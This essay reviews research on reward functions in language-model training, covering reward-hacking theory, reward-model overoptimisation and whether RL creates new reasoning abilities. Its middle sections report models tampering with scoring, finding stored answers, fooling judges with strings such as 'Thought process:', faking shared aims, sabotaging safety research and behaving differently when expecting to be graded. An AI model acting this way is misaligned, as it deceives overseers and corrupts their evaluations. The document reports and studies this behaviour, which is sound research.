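Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This is narrower than the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, because it concerns what goals are and leaves open how anyone learns to reach them.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, the kind that RL textbooks normally use. These rewards depend only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Suppose a designer wants a reward function that will make a learner carry out a task. She might describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of events. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov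 reward can express.

One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The same problem arises in a simpler case, where an agent chooses tea or coffee in the morning and again in the afternoon, and Alice wants it to have one of each. In the afternoon, the reward for coffee must be higher than the reward for tea if the agent had tea that morning, and lower if it had coffee, so no fixed pair of afternoon rewards can work.

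Alice can solve this by counting the morning's drink as part of the afternoon's situation. A language model's situation already includes everything it has written so far, and an outcome-based check takes the whole attempt as input. This limit therefore matters much less for language models than for a robot that senses only its present position.

Another theorem shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so whoever designs the reward needs to know which environment the learner will act in. For a known environment, Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They assumed a finite environment and asked only which behaviour a reward makes best, not whether a learner would find it.

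*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a preference among possible histories and gambles between them. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

1. *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
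3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal indifference*: putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in their value, but only by a factor that depends on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They are enough to guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the entire history. The fifth lets the value $u$ build up one step at a time,

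$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step.

The drinks task breaks the fifth condition because the morning's choice reverses which afternoon drink is better. Absolute limits can break the third and fourth conditions. For example, if a taxi firm wants the fastest trips possible while keeping average risk below a fixed limit, no exchange rate between speed and risk will reproduce its preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines similar problems with multiple objectives, risk aversion, and tasks that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

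These problems matter little for teaching mathematics or programming. The goal "Prove this theorem" meets all five conditions, with a reward of 1 for a valid proof. "Understand this subject" might also meet them, but nobody knows how to compute the reward, so a designer has to substitute something measurable, such as an exam score.

### When a substitute reward is safe

Researchers call such a substitute a *proxy*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner can improve its proxy reward without risk of lowering the true one. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot gets one point for each room it cleans.

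| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |

If the robot switches from the first policy to the second, its score doubles and the owner is worse off. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ come out in opposite orders like this:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

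Lowering the kitchen's value to 2 solves the problem only if the robot can't act at random. Without randomness, cleaning any two rooms earns a true reward of at least 2.5, more than cleaning the kitchen alone. But suppose the robot always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time. It averages 1.5 proxy points and a true reward of 1.75. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 proxy point and a true reward of 2, so the two rewards disagree again.

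Their main theorem generalises this to learners that may use any policy, including random ones. For these learners, a proxy is completely safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The total reward under each function is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each situation. Unless one of those conditions holds, some small shift in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. This is true even among policies that score well on the proxy. Safe but imperfect proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but a language model isn't limited to such a list, because it chooses its tokens at random and their probabilities can change by tiny amounts.

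The theorem shows that failure is possible, not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict, since it also counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward that no learner would come across. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change. They also noted in 2022 that engineers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking. They advised restricting either the policies available to the learner or the amount of optimisation.

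*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test. Reward hacking has happened if training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than a sensible starting policy, such as typical human driving. The robot's one-point-per-room proxy passes this test if the robot has time to clean the whole house, because cleaning all three rooms maximises both rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected by its method can also pass. So a designer can sometimes guarantee that training will not reduce the true reward below its starting level, even though the proxy and true rewards can't agree perfectly.

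### Pushing a learned reward too far

Following the advice to limit optimisation requires knowing how much is too much. This was hard to measure for reward models trained on human preferences, because asking people to judge every new answer is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

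At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the small model's score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For RL, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ and reaches zero at $d \approx 7.4$.

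They also tried *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one that the reward model scores highest is selected. The curve for this method was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose that formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues got better results with larger reward models and more training data. They were surprised that a larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more. In their setup, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Predicting the peak in advance is harder, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*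 (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data.

The curve probably falls because the proxy has consistent mistakes and optimisation has favoured answers that benefit from them. Suppose instead that the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, where both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for luck, so each extra proxy point brings, on average, only half a point of true reward. The true reward still rises, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, a fall requires some other kind of error.

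### Language models as judges

Karpathy's favourite example, which he described to Patel, is a very sudden version of this curve. A model was learning mathematics, with another language model as the judge of its solutions. Training went well until the reward jumped to its maximum, as if the model had completely solved mathematics. Its solutions actually began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks. The judge had never seen anything like that string in its own training, so it had not learned how to score it.

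Karpathy argued that the obvious repair, adding "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, would produce a new judge with different blind spots, and that there is "an infinity" of them. He thought several rounds of repair would probably make new blind spots harder to find, but he wasn't sure.

Judges can also fail on much more ordinary text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model they were training with RL shortened its answers to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the model's answer with it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

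Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty answers on a range of judges. Two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accepted "Thought process:" as correct in roughly 60–90% of cases. GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark up to 35% of the time. On a set of questions from many subjects, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted no string more than about 4% of the time, but on another set o1 accepted "Thought process:" in 11% of cases. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones, and majority voting was not a reliable defence.

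Their fix worked better than Karpathy's argument might suggest. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The new judge's error rate was close to zero on all ten strings, although none of them was in the added data, so it had learned something general about empty answers. But ten fixed strings are an easy test, because a model in training can produce millions of answers and repeats whichever ones earn a reward.

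#### Which mistakes a learner finds

Judges often make mistakes, but most do little harm. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training can tolerate quite a lot of random error. In one experiment it covers, researchers reversed the verdict on up to 40% of questions, and training was often only slower or slightly worse, though one model collapsed at 30%. An error is more dangerous when the learner can find and repeat it, because more attempts then reinforce the error instead of averaging it out.

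Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which error a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already writes a certain kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it, both of which they could measure before training. With 256 answers per training step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A kind that is accepted 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one. The model should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the second exposes a worse flaw in the judge.

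Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs that trained a small Qwen model against seven judges. In all 12, the first string to take over was the one with the highest product. The string that fooled the judge most often came first in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. Of two related judges, the one more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one.

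Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A rare success receives a large advantage, as with Karpathy's three correct attempts in a hundred, so an undeserved reward changes the model more on a hard problem than on an easy one. Hard problems are also the ones laboratories most want their models to learn from.

In two of the runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the string the model was using to exploit the judge, and the model began exploiting a different string 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. That supports Karpathy's view of patching. However, they had planted the strings in the model's earlier training, because a model of this size almost never writes them by itself. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. One judge, a specialist with only half a billion parameters trained to compare answers, was not exploited in any run and accepted none of the 14 strings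 on more than 0.4% of problems.

More open-ended tasks often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked each rubric, then attacked it again after it was repaired, and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Repeated repair still helped. Honest answers outscored exploits on 33% of these tasks afterwards, compared with 0.1% before, and models trained with the repaired rubrics did better. Karpathy seems right that exploits remain after a patch or two, but each round of repair can still make the reward considerably better.

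### Programming tests that accept wrong answers

Automatic tests for programs check only what their author thought to check, though they look much stricter than a model's opinion. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line. The auditors asked three leading models to pass dishonestly, without showing them the checking code. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of such agents. These figures measure how many checks models could defeat when told to cheat, not how often they cheat when simply asked to do the task.

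Tests are also hard to repair. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), one model wrote incorrect programs that passed the existing tests, another wrote extra tests to catch them, and a third judged whether the new tests worked. The judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but when the researchers ran the tests, only one was. Of its 61 judgments that a particular test blocked an exploit, 30 were wrong. Running the code quickly revealed these errors, which is a reason to use mechanical checks wherever possible, including on repaired tests.

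A patch may also block only the visible form of an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and added a new rule whenever a model found a loophole. The models kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds, and their later proposals often followed the wording of the new rules but relied on the same trick. Exploitation persisted unless the patch repaired the reward itself.

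### Reward hacking in leading models

In older examples of reward hacking, the learner had no representation of its designer's goal. In a famous case, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. Today's language models can usually explain what a task is for, but some still exploit the scoring.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research. Sometimes o3 interfered with the scoring or found the stored answer instead of doing the work. This happened in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. It was over 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one of those research tasks, it eventually happened in every run. After o3 made one such plan, METR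 asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR tried adding instructions not to cheat to one task, and they made almost no difference.

o3 received no reward in METR's tests, so these runs show habits it already had. METR infers that training had rewarded similar behaviour. This is plausible because the tests resemble the tasks companies use to train their models, but METR had no access to o3's training.

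In a study published in November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks the company had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave when no test score was at stake, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims or trying to sabotage safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

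The same team prevented most of the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, though the model still exploited them. The rewards were the same with or without this instruction, so the reward function can't fully explain what the model learned. The model's existing associations with cheating seem to have mattered too. This supports part of Karpathy's complaint, because a score for an attempt doesn't specify what the learner should learn from it.

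More recent models cheat less in some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (a company's technical report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | None against cheating | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Programming | Told not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
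| Using a computer's screen | None against cheating | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Told not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

These tasks have no honest solution, so the rates are far higher than we should expect in everyday use. Encouragingly, Mythos Preview cheated much less when told not to, whereas telling o3 not to cheat had made little difference on METR's task.

However, low rates of misbehaviour are becoming harder to interpret, since a model may behave well in a test because it expects to be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also describes cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model more often suspected it was being tested. According to Transformer, Apollo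 therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

METR had warned in 2025 that punishing cheating a monitor detects could have this kind of result, because doing so also rewards cheating the monitor misses. It preferred to use the monitor to find the fault in the scoring program and then fix the program.

### What fragile rewards imply about learning

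The record supports Karpathy's suspicion of reward functions, especially learned ones, but not all rewards are equally suspect. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". A model could still prove something other than what its users meant if the formal statement is wrong, but a person can read the statement of a theorem far more easily than a proof of thousands of lines. That is why proof checkers have been so useful for training and for the mathematical results that came from it.

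Judges are also improving, but unevenly. Lyu and colleagues tried their 14 strings on two recent Qwen models. One accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted the other strings. The other model, from a slightly earlier generation, accepted a single opening bracket on 85%. A newer or more capable judge may still be unsafe, but a laboratory can test judges before training and choose accordingly.

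The fragility of reward functions therefore limits where RL can be used and for how long. Training against a proof checker can run for thousands of steps, but training against a judge of essays or research plans may have to stop early until the judge is fixed. Much of intellectual life consists of work like this. Karpathy later suggested that a council of model judges could make almost anything verifiable, but this will only work if the judges don't miss the same flaws.

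The problem also occurs without RL. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n sampling produced the same rise and fall, although it only selects among the language model's answers and doesn't change the model. The damage comes from selecting hard on an imperfect measure. A learner that reviewed its own work, as Karpathy recommends, would also need a way to tell good work from bad, and its judgment could be wrong. Students misjudge their own learning when they reread a chapter until it feels familiar and mistake familiarity for understanding.

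People also exploit measures that others set for them. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. In the AI industry, Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", or re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the highest scores. These cases show that people respond to incentives, but they aren't evidence that people learn by RL. An admissions officer who understands a rating formula can work out how to exploit it without trying many admissions policies and repeating the ones that scored well.

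METR's human testers could earn more money for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had exploited the scoring in the way that models do. But METR adds that the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them. People also have reputations to protect and have spent years being told not to cheat. The difference between testers and models could come from what the testers were taught, even if people and models learn by similar means.

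## What reward-based training adds to machine reasoning

Training on reward functions has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, even though reward functions may be fragile. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only brings out abilities it gained in pretraining, much as an exam coach can raise a student's marks without teaching her more of the subject. If RL only brings out existing abilities, most of the intellectual learning in these models happened before RL, and even RL's successes would lend some support to Karpathy's doubts.

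### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave a base model, a model that has only been pretrained, problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The published settings imply a set of roughly 200,000 problems, which the model went through 1.6 times. It had no worked solutions to copy. Mechanical checks gave equal weight to a correct result and to placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

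*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reward-based training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors. The model also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

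The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, it broke off, wrote "wait" several times, called this an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek attributes the growing length to the model's own adaptation. That is mostly fair, although both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length.

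*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers a reason why RL should favour long answers. In its example, the task is to say whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A few of the pretraining texts show the count step by step, but most give only the answer. A model that imitates this mixture will usually give only an answer too, and will usually be guessing. RL rewards the long answers more often because they are right more often, so the model shifts towards them. For a simplified kind of model, the paper proves that pretraining followed by RL learns the task efficiently unless the long examples are exponentially rare. Next-token prediction alone would need an extreme amount of data or computation. The model still learns the counting method itself from the pretraining texts, not from RL.

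R1-Zero also had faults that checking its answers couldn't correct. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more imitation learning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores, a trade-off that the original reward did not encourage.

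### One attempt or many

To find out whether R1-Zero's kind of training creates ability, researchers compare a model before and after RL while allowing each version many attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it has a chance $p$ of solving a particular problem each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For example, RL might have the following effect on a model's chances of solving two problems:

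| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After reinforcement learning, the model is eight times as likely to be right on its first attempt. But given 256 attempts, the old version would almost certainly solve problem A and would very probably solve problem B, which the new version can't solve at all.

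Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models in mathematics, programming and problems with images when each had one attempt. The base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could. It gave fairly high probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained version wrote, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

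A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school word problems, the base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25. On the AIME, it had done so for 5 of the 6 clear cases. These samples are small, but the results were similar for programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is almost impossible.

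A small model trained to imitate solutions written by a stronger one solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can introduce new reasoning patterns, whereas current RL can't. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had developed much of its own reasoning through RL, so what the small model learned from it may have originated in RL.

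#### Problems gained and problems lost

A fall in pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that most RL training goes to problems where this measure has no room to rise. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which already puts its pass@256 above 99.99%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it also makes its answers less varied, and the model may stop solving other problems that it used to solve occasionally.

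They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and got these results:

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | After GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | After GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap in its last column is two problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, a related method barely raised single-attempt accuracy on two other tests (from 37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the narrowing seems to come from training for too long.

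Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The model solved some of them after ordinary RL, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain. Some of the new successes could be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. GRPO normally provides no training signal when every attempt fails, but this version gave each failure a score of −1, so training made the wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely.

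RL combined with a little teaching helps more than RL alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 percentage points. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models after three rounds of training in which the model first imitated a teacher's reasoning on 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then practised with RL. This method is closer to schooling than to the training of R1-Zero. The gain doesn't show what reward can do alone, because the model needed a teacher before practice was useful.

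### Random rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing ability, the reward might hardly need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 49.4% and rose with all of them:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
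|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model's gains must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, whatever the reward. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

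It is still puzzling that random rewards push a model in a consistent direction, because their effects should cancel out. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model, which caps the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. If the cap allows growth of 20%, a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can reach 100%. The cap therefore favors habits that are already strong. *Checking the Checkers* reviews work by other researchers who calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains.

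Some of the gain may not be real, because the starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in a series of RL papers, including this one. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company Graphcore, gives the disputed figures as 49.4% and 64.3%. Chen and colleagues reported a base score of 64.5% for the same model, using more lenient rules about where the answer appears, which is consistent with the higher figure. From that starting point, random rewards would have added only about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Random rewards would then give less than half the benefit of correct ones, instead of nearly three-quarters, and part of what both kinds of training taught would be how to present an answer.

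Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably also seen the MATH-500 test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues themselves found that correct rewards did clearly better on AIME 2025, which is more recent than the models' training data. The other rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the model, where training with false rewards appears to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

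Random rewards can also improve a model's scores on newly generated problems, so memorised tests don't fully explain the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied correct and random rewards to versions of an OLMo model saved at successive points in pretraining, then tested them on new arithmetic problems. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. After the developers began adding more carefully chosen and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also made large gains. Two versions that both had 3.5% accuracy before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model's score before RL can be a very poor guide to its score afterwards.

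In one comparison, two versions of a model learned from identical attempts with identical random rewards. The earlier version never got above 9.5%, while one run of the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. That was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards seem to change a model in arbitrary ways, which sometimes improves a well-prepared model. This is strong evidence that pretraining can leave a model with ability that is easy to bring out but doesn't yet show in its scores, but it doesn't show that correct rewards do no more than random ones.

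### New procedures from old steps

It is hard to prove that an ability is new without knowing everything in a model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small formal language and pretraining a model on nothing else. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model was pretrained on long chains of these replacements, with one rule applied at each step. During RL, it had to reduce a given string to a target letter, and it was rewarded only for a well-formed answer that ended in the right letter.

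The model was limited to 256 tokens, too few for even the shortest solution by single steps on the harder problems. It could solve those only by finding shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a" by combining the two rules above. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each shortcut was valid. During RL, the model first got better at single steps and only later began to find valid combinations, which it reused on new problems.

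They also trained a version to imitate its own successful attempts. This version improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. As with the useless detour in Karpathy's example, GRPO could discount such mistakes because they also appeared in failed attempts.

The pretraining data still mattered a great deal. When the reducing steps were scattered through it instead of appearing one after another, RL hardly found the shortcuts, even when the total number of steps was the same. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL assembles procedures from ingredients supplied by pretraining.

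The result also held for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which learned to simplify logical circuits after seeing only single steps. On four levels of difficulty where single steps would not fit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before RL, it had rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. It also correctly applied a shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, though no demonstration had shown that shortcut and no training problem had required it. The model did generalise, but the new shortcut closely resembled the ones it had practised.

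Two papers from 2025 had already argued that RL can extend what a model can do. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, *ProRL* claims that much longer RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the second experiment began with a large pretrained model, which may already have been able to combine skills. Their own design removes that doubt, but it uses a toy language.

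Results from chess fall between the two camps. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely when they had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model. The flat pass@16 is what one would expect if gains on some puzzles roughly balanced losses on others.

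Shen and colleagues could also predict a model's performance after RL from how well it had predicted human moves before RL. Models with better pretraining started RL at a higher level and improved faster, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. As the total amount of computation grew, however, the best share to use for RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for one small model. Pretraining and RL seem to complement each other, so the question of which one created an ability may have no good answer.

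### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from problems that no human had solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

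On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

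Neither model can have recalled these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. The results also expose a weakness in the claim that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, because in long pieces of reasoning, enough extra reliability amounts to a new ability. Suppose an argument needs 10,000 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about once in 22,000 attempts. At 99.99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. A gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step takes the model from almost never finishing to finishing often. These numbers are only illustrative, since real systems can check and repair steps as they go.

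It is harder to say how much RL contributed, because there seems to be no public breakdown of the roles of RL, better pretraining, the computation spent on the search and human help in producing the proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proofs show that a training process that includes RL can lead to original mathematics of the highest order, but not that RL was the part that mattered most.

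These results also do not show that the models learned mathematics as people do, so they do not count against Karpathy's claim about people. But his claim that rewards are unsuited to teaching intellectual problem-solving looks much weaker than it did in 2025, at least for problems whose answers can be checked mechanically.

### Practice that cannot be repeated

Mathematics is also what Patel calls "grindable", because a model can cheaply attempt the same theorem thousands of times. He argued in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that this matters as much as having a check. The two conditions come apart in practice:

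| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a model repeat it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Writing an essay | Only by judgement | Yes |
| Ordering goods from a live website | Yes, at once | No |
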